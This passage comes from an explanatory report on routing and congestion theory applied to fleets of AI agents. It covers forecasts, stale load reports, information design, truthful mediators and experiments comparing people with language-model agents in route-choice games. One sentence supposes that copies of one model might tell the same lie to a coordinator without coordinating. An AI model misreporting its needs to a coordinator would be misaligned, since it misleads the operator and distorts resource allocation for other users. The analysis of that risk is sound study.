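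Correcting the forecast with the new times makes matters worse. The forecast now shows B as 20 seconds faster, so 70 agents take it, and A ends up 60 seconds faster. The only forecast that stays correct once published is that A is about 6.7 seconds faster. It sends about 57 agents to A and 43 to B, which makes A faster by that same amount. Mathematicians call such a value a fixed point, meaning that the process returns the same value it is given.

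The operator can find a forecast that stays correct after agents react to it by simulating their reaction, rather than experimenting on live traffic. After each simulation, the operator moves the forecast only part of the way towards the result. If each step covers a quarter of the gap, the forecast advantage goes from 20 seconds to 10, then 7.5, then 6.9. DynaMIT, a prediction system from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology that grew out of a US research programme of the 1990s, runs this kind of loop inside a traffic simulator. The forecast's accuracy depends on how well the simulator models the users. If the operator assumes that half the agents will read the forecast and all of them do, the published figure will be wrong.

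Agents that always take the faster endpoint, however small the difference, are harder to guide. Any forecast that favours A sends all 100 agents there, which makes the forecast false. The only true forecast is 60 seconds on both endpoints, which requires 60 agents on A and 40 on B but gives no agent a reason to prefer either. Something other than the forecast has to produce the split, such as a weighted random draw or a separate recommendation to each agent. Copies of one model probably behave more like this than drivers do.

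A true forecast can also describe a bad state. In Pigou's example, the forecast "100 seconds on both endpoints" is true at the user equilibrium, where the average time is 25 seconds above the lowest possible.

Guidance can avoid this circularity by relying on a forecast of something it doesn't change, such as the number of agents that will arrive. *Improving the Price of Anarchy via Predictions in Parallel-Link Networks* (Christodoulou, Christoforidis and colleagues, 2025) uses a demand forecast to set threshold delays or charges, like the one on the quick endpoint earlier, for parallel links whose delay rises linearly with load. When a link exceeds its ideal load, its delay, including any charge, jumps to at least that of the slowest link in use. If the forecast is right, self-interested users settle on the system optimum and nobody incurs an added delay or charge. However wrong the forecast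 is, the total delay, counting charges as delay, is at most twice the optimum, and the paper proves that no scheme that reaches the optimum under a correct forecast can guarantee a lower limit. Without any intervention the limit is 4/3 of the optimum, so using a very bad forecast can be worse than not intervening.

### Old reports

Moshe Ben-Akiva, André de Palma and Isam Kaysi described in 1991 how accurate information can make traffic worse. What they called "overreaction" occurs when so many drivers respond to a report that the congestion moves to the other road. What they called "concentration" occurs because uninformed drivers misjudge the roads in different ways, which spreads them out. Good information removes these mistakes, so drivers with similar tastes choose the same road at the same time.

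Overreaction is easiest to see when the load report is slightly old. Suppose 100 agents use two identical endpoints that each take n seconds with n users, and the report is one round old. If every agent chooses again each round and goes to the endpoint with the lower reported load, all 100 land on the same one. The next report shows them all there, so they all move to the other. They keep switching together and average 100 seconds, although every report accurately describes the previous round. Agents that ignored the reports and picked at random would average 50.5 seconds.

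The swings shrink if only a random share p of the agents choose again in each round. The traffic then settles into a cycle in which the fuller endpoint has 100/(2 − p) users.

| Share choosing again each round | Users on the fuller endpoint | Average time | Rounds until 90% have left a failed endpoint |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 100 | 100 seconds | 1 |
| Half | 67 | 56 seconds | 4 |
| A tenth | 53 | 50 seconds | 22 |

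A fleet that adjusts slowly hardly swings, but it keeps sending work to a broken server for a long time, as the last column shows. An operator would probably want a slow rule for ordinary differences in load and a separate, fast one for failures. Another option is to make late information less precise. *Obscuring digital route choice information prevents delay-induced congestion* (2021) reports that result in its title.

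Limiting who gets the information can have a similar effect even when it is fresh. *Strategic Information Provision in Routing Games*, by Tavafoghi and Teneketzis, summarises an earlier model in which the condition of one of two routes is uncertain. When few drivers were informed, all drivers did better than with no information. As more were informed, the total benefit fell, eventually below its level with no information. People may adapt in time, since a laboratory experiment in *Congestion Information and Efficiency* found that informing every user was counterproductive in the short run but better than no information in the long run. Agents that start each task with no memory of the last one may never reach that long-run improvement.

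### Two random choices

The computer scientist Michael Mitzenmacher studied a simple way to spread requests across a large group of servers, which is to pick two at random and use the less loaded one. Suppose many identical servers are each busy 90% of the time, and requests arrive at random and need random amounts of work. If each request goes to a random server, its average time there, including the wait, is 10 times the average processing time. With two random choices, it is 2.6 times. At 99% load, the figures are 100 and 5.4. Most of this gain requires checking only one extra queue, not the whole system.

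Those figures assume up-to-date queue lengths. Mitzenmacher also analysed old reports and found that sending every job to the server that looks emptiest can be worse than choosing at random, while choosing the emptier-looking of two random servers works well over a wide range of delays. Extending the earlier example to ten endpoints shows why. If all 100 agents act on the same old report and choose the emptiest endpoint, they average 100 seconds. If each compares two random endpoints in that report, the most popular endpoint gets only about 20 agents, and the average is about 15 seconds. Random choice averages about 11 seconds, so ignoring a report this old is slightly better still. With only two endpoints, comparing two doesn't help, because every agent compares the same pair and chooses the same endpoint.

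For agents, the rule conflicts with caching, because a server picked at random probably doesn't have the agent's conversation cached. One compromise would be to apply the rule when a task starts and then stay with the chosen server unless its queue becomes very long.

Two random choices also work less well when servers differ in speed or distance. *Joint Network-and-Server Congestion in Multi-Source Traffic Allocation* (Sarkar and Krishnamachari, 2026) proposes a price signal for that case. Each server computes a congestion price from its own load, like a marginal-cost toll, and broadcasts it. Each source of traffic then adjusts how it divides its requests among the servers. If the division stops changing and no server is overloaded, the result is the system optimum. Before then, sources that all react to the same prices at once could overfill a server with a low price. The method therefore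 makes them all adjust by a common, limited step, much like letting only a tenth of the agents choose again. The paper proves that the resting point is optimal, but its evidence that the process gets there is numerical and comes from a static test case. The method also requires sources to respond to the price as told, which is more natural for one operator's routers than for competing clients.

### When knowing more routes hurts

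Besides reporting how busy known routes are, guidance can reveal routes that users didn't know about. This can harm the users it informs, even when the guidance is current and correct. *Informational Braess' Paradox* (Acemoglu, Makhdoumi and colleagues, 2016) gives a numerical example, restated below for agents.

A fleet of 170 agents must search a code base and then run a test. Five services are available, and each slows down with the number n of its own users, except for the private test run:

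- a new search index, which takes n/4 seconds;
- an old search index, which takes 15 + n/2 seconds;
- a shared test server, which takes 2n/3 seconds;
- a private test run, which always takes 40 seconds;
- an all-in-one service that does both jobs in n/2 seconds.

One company's 130 agents know about the old index, the shared test server and the all-in-one service. Another company's 40 agents know about the new index, the private test run and the all-in-one service. At equilibrium, 30 of the first company's agents use the old index and the shared test server, and the other 100 use the all-in-one service. The second company's 40 agents all use the new index and the private test run. Every job takes 50 seconds.

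Then somebody tells the first company about the new index. The first agent to try it finishes in about 30 seconds, so others follow, until 60 of them are using it together with the shared test server. This makes the new index too crowded for the second company's agents, who move to the all-in-one service, which then has 110 users. Every job in both companies now takes 55 seconds, which is 5 seconds longer than before for the first company. Its agents can't recover that time by going back to the old index, because that route now takes 55 seconds too. Telling the second company about the remaining services wouldn't help either, since jobs also take 55 seconds at the equilibrium where everyone knows about every service. The gaps in what each company knew had kept their agents from slowing each other down as much.

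Acemoglu and colleagues proved that extra knowledge can never hurt the group that receives it if the network is a chain of blocks in which every route through a block has at least one link of its own. Every other layout allows the paradox for some set of delays. A row of parallel servers meets the condition, and so does a series of stages with parallel servers at each stage. In the example, the search stage followed by the test stage would meet it, but the all-in-one service that bypasses both stages breaks it. The ordinary Braess paradox can't occur in this example, since no link crosses between workflows.

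The condition is milder when one group learns the links it was missing and everybody else already knows every link. That group can then lose only if the network also allows the ordinary paradox. Differences in knowledge don't raise the worst-case ratio of total delay at equilibrium to the optimum, which remains 4/3 when delay on each link rises linearly with traffic.

Acemoglu and colleagues conclude that the paradox is hard to rule out in practice, since few real networks have a safe layout. However, the theorem shows only that harmful delays exist for each unsafe layout, not how often real delays are of that kind. *How does information affect asymmetric congestion games?* (2019) adds that ring-shaped networks are immune, and that all networks are immune under another definition of performance, closer to that of the original Braess paradox. Whether the paradox counts as common therefore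 depends partly on whose losses one measures. An operator can at least check quickly whether a layout is safe, because the test takes time proportional to the size of the network.

### A recommendation worth obeying

An operator that knows more than its users can try to steer them by choosing who learns what, without changing the rules or payoffs. Economists study this as information design. *Reducing Congestion Through Information Design* (Das, Kamenica and Mirka, 2025, a reprint of a 2017 paper) applies it to roads with uncertain conditions and shows that suitable signals can reduce congestion. *Bayesian Persuasion and Information Design* (Kamenica, 2019), a review of the field, notes that the signals in the 2017 paper's example eliminate the entire loss from drivers choosing their own routes.

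Tavafoghi and Teneketzis give a numerical example with two states, which can be converted into seconds without changing the result. Eighty agents share two endpoints. The steady endpoint takes 40 + n seconds when n agents use it. The variable one takes n seconds on a good day and 80 + n on a bad day, and 40% of days are good. Every agent knows these figures, but only the operator knows whether the day is good or bad.

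| What the operator does | Steady / variable on a good day | Steady / variable on a bad day | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reveals nothing | 44 / 36 | 44 / 36 | 84 seconds |
| Announces the kind of day to everyone | 20 / 60 | 60 / 20 | 84 seconds |
| Recommends an endpoint to each agent privately | 30 / 50 | 50 / 30 | 81.5 seconds |

The truthful announcement doesn't reduce the average delay, because the agents overreact to it. Too many rush to the variable endpoint on good days, and too many avoid it on bad days. Tavafoghi and Teneketzis proved that in this model, where delay functions are linear, every public announcement gives the same average delay. With curved delay functions, public information can help or harm, depending on the shapes of the curves.

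The private recommendations lead to the system optimum if the agents obey. The operator recommends the variable endpoint to more agents on good days, so an agent that gets this recommendation can infer that the day is good with a probability of about 53%. It expects to take 78.4 seconds if it obeys and 79.5 if it switches to the steady endpoint. An agent with a recommendation for the steady endpoint expects to take 84.3 seconds if it obeys and 92.9 if it switches. Both do best by obeying, as long as the others obey too.

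The one-second margin in the first case is thin, and it depends on how useful the operator's knowledge is. Suppose the variable endpoint varied half as much and took 20 + n seconds on good days and 60 + n on bad ones. The best split would then send 45 agents to the variable endpoint and 35 to the steady one on good days, and the reverse on bad days. But an agent told to use the variable endpoint would expect to wait 81.2 seconds there and 80.4 at the steady one, so it would ignore the recommendation. The operator would have to settle for a worse split that agents would follow. In general, the operator can reach the optimum more easily when the two endpoints differ less on average and the variable one varies more.

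This result depends on strong assumptions about the users. They must know the odds and the operator's rule, reason correctly from them, care only about their own expected time, and be unable to see the state for themselves. On a bad day, 30 of the 80 agents wait 110 seconds when they could have had 90, and they accept this only because they can't tell that the day is bad. An agent that checked a status page, timed a trial request or exchanged information with another agent would find out. If all of them did so, the average would go back to 84 seconds.

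Experience has a similar effect. Tavafoghi and Teneketzis extended the model to two days and let drivers who took the variable route on the first day learn its condition. The guide could then achieve less overall. In some cases its best policy was to promise full disclosure on the second day, so that nobody had a reason to explore on the first. If the guide could remember who disobeyed and withhold advice from them later, it could produce almost any traffic pattern among patient users over a long enough period. Tavafoghi and Teneketzis set this aside as impractical and perhaps undesirable on roads, but a model provider could do it because it logs every call.

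The guide also needs to be credible. In the standard theory, Kamenica explains, the sender can commit in advance to a rule linking its messages to the facts. An operator that secretly favoured its own agents on bad days would break that rule, and agents that suspected this would stop drawing the intended conclusions from its messages. The review also suggests that a routing service can withhold information safely only if users have no rival service to turn to.

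*Information Design for Regulating Traffic Flows under Uncertain Network State* (2019) analyses the case in which only some travellers get the signal, so the authority has to design it around their share. Agents that follow instructions without working out their own advantage would obey even where the theory predicts that they wouldn't. The obedience condition therefore matters most for agents that act for different clients and can check whether obeying is to their advantage.

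### Telling the coordinator the truth

So far we have assumed that the operator knows everything about the users and more than they do about the endpoints. In practice it often has to ask what each job needs, and clients may misreport this for their own benefit. In the earlier pricing example, 50 clients had a person waiting and 50 ran background jobs. Suppose a coordinator gives the quick endpoint, at no charge, to every job that its client calls urgent. A background client can then save about 50 seconds by lying. A toll of 20 cents, which is within the range that separated the two groups in that example, costs a background client more than those 50 seconds are worth to it.

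The toll works here because the coordinator already knows roughly what to charge. If it has to work out the tolls from users' reports, users can benefit from lying in two new ways. A false report may lower the toll on the route the liar intends to take, or it may change the coordinator's advice to others so that fewer of them take that route.

*Inducing Approximately Optimal Flow Using Truthful Mediators* (Rogers, Roth and colleagues, 2015) describes a coordinator that solves both problems. Each user reports where its trip starts and ends, or declines to take part. The coordinator suggests a route to each participant and posts one toll per link, the same for everyone. Users don't have to report truthfully or follow the suggestion.

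The coordinator first computes a nearly optimal routing with a method that adds random noise at each step. It then counts the users on each link, adds noise to the counts, and sets marginal-cost tolls from the noisy totals. A few users may still be able to do much better on another route, so the coordinator moves them to it. The noise ensures that no single report has much influence on the tolls or on anybody else's suggested route, a property called "joint differential privacy". A user's report still has a large effect on that user's own suggested route, so a lie gives the liar a route for a trip they don't want to make and changes almost nothing else. Because the tolls make the suggested routes nearly the best available, a truthful user has little reason to depart from them.

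It is then an approximate equilibrium for users to report their trips truthfully and follow the recommended routes, whatever trips others want to make. Users therefore need no beliefs about one another's trips, whereas the information-design result required them to know the probabilities.

The bound on what a user can still gain by lying grows like m^(3/2) × n^(4/5) for n users and m links, leaving out constants and logarithmic factors. Travel times in a crowded network grow roughly in proportion to n, so the possible gain shrinks slowly as a share of the trip, and halving that share takes 32 times as many users. The bound falls below n seconds, the longest delay the model allows on a link, at about 180 users with two links and about 30 million with ten. The theorem therefore guarantees very little for a fleet of a few hundred agents on a realistic set of endpoints. The actual gain from lying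 may be far smaller than the bound, but that would need testing.

Only some of the assumptions fit agents well. Rogers and colleagues require delays that rise smoothly and never jump much when one user arrives, which excludes a model server close to its capacity. The model also assumes that all users weigh the toll against time at the same rate, and that they report only the start and end of a trip, not its urgency. Most importantly, the guarantee covers only one user who lies alone. A company with 25 of 100 agents could have all of them misreport together, and the noise that hides one report doesn't hide 25. Copies of one model might even tell the same lie without coordinating.

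## Route-choice experiments with people and AI agents

In a laboratory experiment on route choice, the experimenter sets the cost of every route, so the user equilibrium and the system optimum are easy to compute. Experiments with people came first, and they provide a baseline for the later ones with language models.

### People on two roads

Selten, Chmura and colleagues (2007), in *Commuters route choice behaviour*, had groups of 18 students choose between a main road and a side road 200 times in a row. A trip took 6 + 2n units of time on the main road and 12 + 3n on the side road, where n is the number of people on that road. At the user equilibrium, 12 people take the main road, 6 take the side road and every trip takes 30 units. The system optimum, with 11 people on the main road and 7 on the side road, is barely better, so the game mainly tests whether people find the equilibrium.

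In each of the twelve sessions, the mean number of people on the side road was within 0.17 of six. But the number kept varying until the last round, with a standard deviation of between 1.5 and 1.9 people. Under the game's rules, swings of this size add a little less than one unit to the average trip.

In half of the sessions, people learned only the travel time on their own road, and in the other half they learned the times on both roads. The fuller feedback slightly lowered the average standard deviation, from 1.78 to 1.67, and the number of people changing roads per round, from 4.8 to 4.3. Selten and colleagues suggest that people who see only their own road's time have to try the other road occasionally to find out its travel time. The people who switched most tended to earn least.

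The students also reacted to the same experience in opposite ways. About 44% were "direct" responders, who tended to leave a road after a slow trip. Another 14% were "contrary" responders, who tended to leave a road after a fast trip, apparently expecting others to crowd onto it. The rest showed no strong pattern. Opposite reactions partly cancel out, which probably helped keep the averages near equilibrium.

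People don't have to start out different for this to happen. Selten and colleagues also simulated 18 identical players who became more likely to repeat choices that had worked well. Chance gave each player a different history, so they developed different habits, and the simulated sessions resembled the human ones. Copies of an AI agent can therefore come to behave differently if each one keeps its own record of results and acts on it.

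### People on a network with a shortcut

In *Choice of routes in congested traffic networks* (2009), Rapoport, Kugler and colleagues tested the Braess paradox. Groups of 18 people made 40 choices on a network with two routes and 40 on the same network with a free link added between the routes. Each original route had one segment that cost each user 10 points times the number of people on it, and one that always cost 210 points. At equilibrium, a trip costs 300 points without the link and 360 with it, because everyone takes the shortcut.

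As people gained experience, the groups moved towards the equilibrium even though their earnings dropped sharply. On average, 14.8 of the 18 players took the shortcut, according to *The Effect of State Representation on LLM Agent Behavior* (Goodyear, Guo and Johari, 2025), which later repeated the experiment with AI agents. The order in which people used the two networks made no difference.

*Degrading network capacity may improve performance* (Gisches and Rapoport, 2012) used a network that was harder to understand, with four original routes and two added links. Ten groups of 18 played 60 rounds with the links and then 60 without them. After each round, participants in five groups learned how many people had taken each route and at what cost, while those in the other five learned only about their own route.

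| Average cost of a trip | Full feedback | Own route only | Equilibrium |
|---|---|---|---|
| With the added links | 233 | 227 | 240 |
| Without them | 199 | 197 | 190 |

Full feedback made trips slightly more expensive on both networks. With the links in place, it helped people learn to use the shortcuts faster. In the last ten rounds, an average of 15.8 of 18 people used one of the shortcut routes with full feedback, compared with 14.9 without it. Individuals behaved very differently from one another. In a typical session, one player never changed route in either network and four others changed almost every round, yet the group ended up close to equilibrium.

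### Fifty copies of one model

In *Warned alike, AI agents avoid the less-crowded road while people take it*, Ezaki, Imura and Nishinari (2026) gave groups of 50 AI agents a two-road game. The roads are identical, and a road used by n of N commuters takes 20 + 80 × n/N minutes. An even split, which gives everyone a 60-minute trip, is both the user equilibrium and the system optimum. No agent has to give anything up for the group to do well, so any time above 60 minutes is a failure to coordinate.

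Each choice was a separate call to GPT-5.4 mini, a small OpenAI model, with its reasoning mode off. The prompt contained the rules, the agent's road and travel time on each of the last five days, the day's traffic broadcast, and an instruction to consider how other drivers might react to the same information. The agents' prompts differed only in these histories and in a sentence about how much a slow commute bothered the agent. Each agent's road on the first day was random.

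The broadcast had four versions. The first gave no report, the second gave yesterday's travel times on both roads, and the third gave a tip naming the road that had been less crowded. The fourth added a warning to that tip that "many drivers are expected to see this same information" and switch, which might congest the road. Each version ran ten times, for 60 days each time. The travel times below are medians for days 6 to 60.

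| Broadcast | Agents choosing yesterday's quieter road | Agents changing road each day | Average trip |
|---|---|---|---|
| No report | 96% | 99% | 96 minutes |
| Yesterday's times | 69% | 66% | 71 minutes |
| Tip | 54% | 71% | 64 minutes |
| Tip plus warning | 4% | 7% | 95 minutes |

If every agent had flipped a coin, the average trip would have taken 60.8 minutes, so all four groups did worse than chance.

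With no report, the agents herded on their own experience. In one run, the split between the two roads went from 21 and 29 on the first day to 29 and 21 on the second. All 29 agents on the slower road then switched, and 19 of the other 21 stayed, so the split became 2 and 48. From then on, nearly every agent changed roads every day. The previous section described this kind of swing among agents that all act on the same old report, but here a bad trip the day before was enough to cause it.

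The warning had the opposite effect and was just as bad. About 96% of the agents stayed on one road while the other was nearly empty. They avoided the empty road because they expected a rush there, so the rush never came and the next day's broadcast repeated the warning. A forecast has to account for this reaction to stay accurate after it is published.

This frozen state is not a user equilibrium. With 47 agents on one road and 3 on the other, a trip on the crowded road takes 95.2 minutes. If only one agent switched, it would be the fourth on the other road and its trip would take 26.4 minutes, 69 minutes less. In groups of 20, agents switched after only 3% of slow days. The few that reached the fast road almost always went back to the slow one the next day.

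The state was also stable. When Ezaki and colleagues continued all ten runs to day 100, none left it. Adding the previous day's travel times to the warning cut the average trip only to 86 minutes, with 13% of agents taking the quieter road. A more strongly worded warning gave a worse average of nearly 100 minutes. Of two paraphrases, one had the same effect as the original and the other gave 83 minutes, so small changes in wording can matter.

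Replacing the broadcast broke the pattern. On day 31, the agents began to receive the previous day's travel times instead of the warning, and at least 96% of them moved to the empty road at once. That day was as slow as before because the crowd had only changed roads, but the average fell to about 70 minutes within a few days. Agents that went from receiving the times to receiving the warning all avoided the recommended road on the first day. The agents' behaviour depended much more on the current message than on their past experience, so a fleet like this is easy to steer, whether well or badly.

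Ezaki and colleagues ran the same game with simulated drivers that follow a standard model of human learning, in which each driver keeps an estimate of each road's travel time and usually chooses the faster one. Publishing yesterday's times raised these drivers' average trip from 61 to 91 minutes, whereas it lowered the AI agents' from 96 to 71. An operator who tests a broadcast on simulated drivers of this kind could therefore be wrong even about whether it will shorten or lengthen agents' trips.

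### Bias and variation

A short calculation shows why the first and last broadcasts cost about the same. If a share p of the commuters takes one road, the average trip takes

p(20 + 80p) + (1 − p)(20 + 80(1 − p)) = 60 + 160(p − ½)² minutes.

Only the distance from an even split matters, so the formula also holds if p is replaced by f, the share of agents choosing yesterday's quieter road. Averaged over many days, the squared distance separates into two parts:

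average trip = 60 + 160 × (mean of f − ½)² + 160 × (variance of f).

The middle term is the loss from bias, a steady tendency to choose or avoid the quieter road. The last term is the loss from day-to-day variation in that tendency.

With no report, the crowd moved every day. The mean of f was 0.96, so bias added about 34 minutes of delay and variation added almost none. With the warning, the crowd never moved. The mean was 0.04, which is just as far from one half, so bias added the same 34 minutes and the average delay was the same. Yesterday's times added about 6 minutes through bias and 5 through variation. The tip added only 0.4 minutes through bias and 4 through variation.

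Different wording might correct a bias, but reducing variation requires agents that react less uniformly from day to day. If 50 agents chose independently, variation would add only 0.8 minutes, so most of the 4 or 5 minutes came from agents reacting alike.

### Warning some of the agents

One message made agents choose the quieter road and another made them avoid it, so giving each message to part of the group should balance the two. Ezaki and colleagues tried this with groups of 20, giving some agents the warning and the rest the previous day's travel times.

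| Agents warned, out of 20 | 0 | 5 | 10 | 15 | 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average trip in minutes | 71 | 65 | 69 | 80 | 95 |

In groups of 50, travel time was lowest, at 63.5 minutes, when 12 agents, or about a quarter, were warned. Simple averaging gives nearly the same share. About 70% of the agents that saw the times chose the quieter road, compared with 4% of those that saw the warning, so warning 30% of the agents should split the group evenly. By this reasoning, the trip should take about 60 minutes with 12 agents warned, and the few extra minutes show that variation remains even when the bias is gone.

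Mixed messages did no better than the plain tip, at 64 minutes, and both did worse than coin flips. Mixed messages also require the operator to know how strongly each message affects the model in use, and these effects can change with the next model.

### Other models and more reasoning

The next table gives the average trip for other models and settings, each with 50 agents and five runs per message. The first row uses only the matching five runs from the main experiment, so its figures differ slightly from those above.

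| Model and setting | Tip | Tip plus warning |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 mini, no reasoning | 65 | 94 |
| GPT-5.4 mini, low reasoning | 67 | 70 |
| GPT-5.4 mini, medium reasoning | 62 | 75 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 85 | 88 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 78 | 83 |
| GPT-6 Luna, no reasoning | 68 | 78 |
| GPT-6 Luna, medium reasoning (its default) | 92 | 90 |

The warning added between 3 and 29 minutes in every row except the last. Claude Haiku and Gemini Flash didn't freeze, but only about a quarter of their agents followed even the plain tip. For these two models, the warning strengthened the bias, which added 12.5 and 10.7 minutes, but it also steadied the agents' behaviour, which cut 9.8 and 5.4 minutes. The net change was small because these two larger effects partly cancelled out.

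When there was a warning, reasoning helped GPT-5.4 mini. About a quarter of its agents took the recommended road, and no run froze. However, GPT-6 Luna, a newer model, did much worse with reasoning than without it. At its default setting, it froze in all ten runs, including the five with no warning. Under the plain tip, 88% of the reasons its agents gave mentioned other drivers switching or crowding, compared with 61% for GPT-5.4 mini without reasoning. Ezaki and colleagues point out that stated reasons may not reflect what drives a choice, but these fit the explanation that the model predicts others will follow the tip and so avoids the road without being warned.

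More reasoning doesn't solve this problem for identical agents. If each expects the others to take the empty road, they all avoid it, but if each reasons one step further and expects the others to avoid it, they all take it.

### People in the same game

Ezaki and colleagues then recruited 240 people online for twelve groups of 20, each playing 40 rounds. Six groups saw yesterday's times and six saw the tip with the warning. People earned a fixed £4.50 plus up to £2 for shorter trips.

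Both sets of groups stayed close to an even split between the two routes. The average trip took 62.0 minutes with the times and 61.8 with the warning, almost exactly what it would take if 20 travelers each chose a route by coin flip. In groups of 20 GPT-5.4 mini agents, the average trip took 73 minutes with the times and 96 with the warning.

However, some people nearly always took the quieter road and others nearly always avoided it. Each person tended to do the same in both halves of the game, so their choices weren't random. As in the experiment by Selten and colleagues, the opposing habits balanced out. The agents all had roughly the same tendency, and they differed from each other about as little as they would by chance alone.

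The comparison between people and agents has weaknesses. The people played for money and at a different time from the agents. The agents' prompt also told them to consider how others might react, and the people's instructions didn't. All four versions of the prompt contained that request, so it can't explain the difference between the tip and the warning. But it may have made agents more likely to act on the warning, and Ezaki and colleagues didn't test a prompt without it.

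### People among agents

In 24 more groups of 20, another 240 people played alongside GPT-5.4 mini agents, all with the tip and the warning. The people knew that some players were AI, but not how many or which ones. The agents weren't told about the people.

| Agents in the group of 20 | Average trip, everyone | People | Agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 61 | 61 | 61 |
| 10 | 62 | 57 | 67 |
| 15 | 71 | 44 | 80 |

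The agents kept avoiding the recommended road, and the people learned to take it. In groups with 15 agents, people chose it 62% of the time in the first few rounds and 95% in the last ten. They did this without a good idea of how much of the group was AI. When asked afterwards, they guessed between 63% and 69% on average, whether the true share was 25%, 50% or 75%.

Five people can do little to offset 15 agents that all take the same road. Their best option is to all take the other road, which gives the agents 80 minutes, the people 40 and the group an average of 70. The observed average was 71. If the people had kept to the even split they showed among themselves, the average would have been about 80 under the cost rule.

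The group average doesn't show how the delay was divided between people and agents. No agent in any of the mixed groups averaged less than 60 minutes, whereas 129 of the 240 people did. If agents like these worked for clients, the delay would fall on the clients, and the people who chose for themselves would benefit. A provider that monitored only average delay wouldn't notice this difference.

In all eight sets of three groups, the split was more uneven with 15 agents than with 5, and much of that follows from arithmetic once the agents move together. But recruitment weakens the evidence for the trend, because groups that needed more people filled up first and several sets recruited at the same times. The formal test gives p = 0.004 only if the sets are independent, and the more cautious versions can't reach the usual 5% threshold.

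### How agents see the past

An agent's choice depends on the text in front of it, including how that text presents earlier rounds. Goodyear and colleagues varied this with groups of 18 agents running on GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model, which played 40 rounds on each of Rapoport and colleagues' two networks. They tried all eight combinations of three choices:

- the agent sees a full transcript of the game so far, including its own earlier replies, or a short table of results;
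- the results are its payoffs or its "regret", meaning how much more it would have earned on the best route;
- it sees everyone's choices or only its own.

On the network without the shortcut, the average number of agents on each route was close to nine in almost every version, but a group that rushes back and forth between two routes also averages nine on each. The share of agents on the less crowded route in each round is more informative. It was about 15% with full transcripts and about 40% with summaries, compared with 41% if agents chose by coin flip. Under the game's cost rule, a 15% share implies an average trip of at least 344 points and a 40% share about 304, compared with 300 for an even split.

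Goodyear and colleagues suggest that a full transcript led their agents to focus on the most recent round. That would make them behave like Ezaki and colleagues' agents that received no report, which switched away from whichever road had been slow the day before. Goodyear and colleagues' agents also changed routes less often when they saw only their own choices. When they saw everyone's, they often reasoned about what the others would do next, but then drew the wrong conclusion or reached the right one and didn't act on it.

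On the network with the shortcut, presentation mattered even more.

| What the players saw | Players on the shortcut, out of 18 |
|---|---|
| Full transcript, payoffs, everyone's choices | 4.7 |
| Full transcript, payoffs, own choices | 8.3 |
| Full transcript, regret, own choices | 17.5 |
| Summary, regret, own choices | 17.7 |
| People in the original experiment | 14.8 |
| Equilibrium | 18 |

Goodyear and colleagues measure success by closeness to equilibrium, and agents given summaries with regret came closer to it than people did. That equilibrium is worse for the fleet as a whole, because each trip costs 360 points instead of 300. Regret measures only what an agent could have gained by choosing differently, so it leaves out the delay its choice caused others. Feedback that helps an agent serve its own client can therefore push a fleet into the Braess trap faster. An operator who owns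 all the agents might do better to report the total travel time to them, though Goodyear and colleagues didn't test that.

### Forty commuters that settled down

In *LLM-ABM for Transportation*, Liu, Yang and Yin (2025) wanted to use language models to stand in for people in traffic planning. In their experiment, 40 agents chose between two routes each day for 20 days. The first route took 20 + 3n minutes with n users, and the second took 40 + n. On the first day, all 40 agents took the first route, which looked faster when empty, and the trip took 140 minutes. After six days of adjustment, 15 were on the first route and 25 on the second. Both routes then took 65 minutes, and the agents stayed at this equilibrium.

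The system optimum in this game is only about half a minute better per trip, so we can learn little from the result about the losses from self-chosen routes. It does show that language-model agents can split between two routes and stay split, which the agents of Ezaki and colleagues never did.

The prompts made this easier by giving each agent a record of its past trips, making it reluctant to change its habits, and reminding it that other drivers were adjusting too. The agents didn't simulate other drivers' choices in detail. Liu and colleagues describe what each part does in a second game, a version of Vickrey's bottleneck in which 40 agents choose when to leave for work. Without the reluctance to change, agents overreacted to every delay, and the group took longer to settle or never did. Without the reminder about other drivers, they left earlier and earlier to avoid congestion but ran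 into it again each time. With both, arrivals over the last days spread fairly evenly from 8:30 to 9:07, close to the theoretical pattern of 8:24 to 9:04.

Liu and colleagues added these features to make the agents resemble people, so the experiment can't show that agents would settle without them. An operator doesn't need its agents to resemble people, but could use the same instructions because they work.

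### Why the results differ

The structure of the game is part of the explanation. On the network with the shortcut, equilibrium requires all agents to make the same choice, which copies of one model do easily. On two similar roads, it requires them to split between the roads. Goodyear and colleagues' agents came closest to equilibrium in the first kind of game, and Ezaki and colleagues tested only the second. Agents that seem rational in the first may still crowd onto one road in the second.

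Another part of the explanation is how many agents switch routes at once. In the theory of old load reports, swings shrink when only a random share of users chooses again each round. Liu and colleagues' prompts made agents reluctant to switch, which has much the same effect, as does human habit. About a quarter of Selten and colleagues' students changed roads in a typical round, compared with 99% of the agents that had no report. But low switching only helps near a good split. The agents with the warning hardly switched at all, and their travel time stayed at 95 minutes.

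Thinking about other drivers helped agents in one study and seems to have hurt them in another. Liu and colleagues' reminder stopped a spiral of earlier departures, but the warning in the two-road game kept agents off an empty road. This may be because the reminder was only a general note that others were adjusting, while the warning included a prediction of which way they would go. Identical agents move together when they all act on the same specific prediction, whereas a general caution may make them react less.

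Memory probably also matters, but the evidence is mixed. The simulated players of Selten and colleagues came to behave differently because each built up its own habits over 200 rounds. The agents of Ezaki and colleagues had only five days of history. When the warning was present, all five runs froze even when the agents were given their full history, so a language model doesn't necessarily form a habit from reading a long record.

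None of these explanations has been tested directly across the studies, which differ in game, prompt and model. Differences between models could alone produce much of the disagreement. With the same game and plain tip, the average trip ranged from 62 to 92 minutes depending on the model and its reasoning setting. A useful experiment would add Liu and colleagues' reluctance to the two-road game or, as Ezaki and colleagues suggest, mix several models in one group. Agents could also draw a private random number before each choice, a remedy researchers have tried in games about choosing servers.

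## Shared-capacity experiments with AI agents

When endpoints reject requests they can't handle, a group that crowds onto one endpoint leaves capacity unused on the others, and some jobs go unfinished. Several experiments in 2026 put AI agents in this situation.

### A service that recovers while listed as down

Ezaki, Imura and Nishinari (2026), in *Groups of AI agents underuse resources despite shared evidence of increased capacity*, gave 16 agents one job each and two simulated endpoints, service A and service B. In each of four rounds, every agent with an unfinished job chose A, B or waiting. When a service received more requests than it could handle, it chose which to accept at random. Refused agents could try again in the next round, but jobs still unfinished after the fourth round expired. The agents were each told to finish their own job and couldn't communicate.

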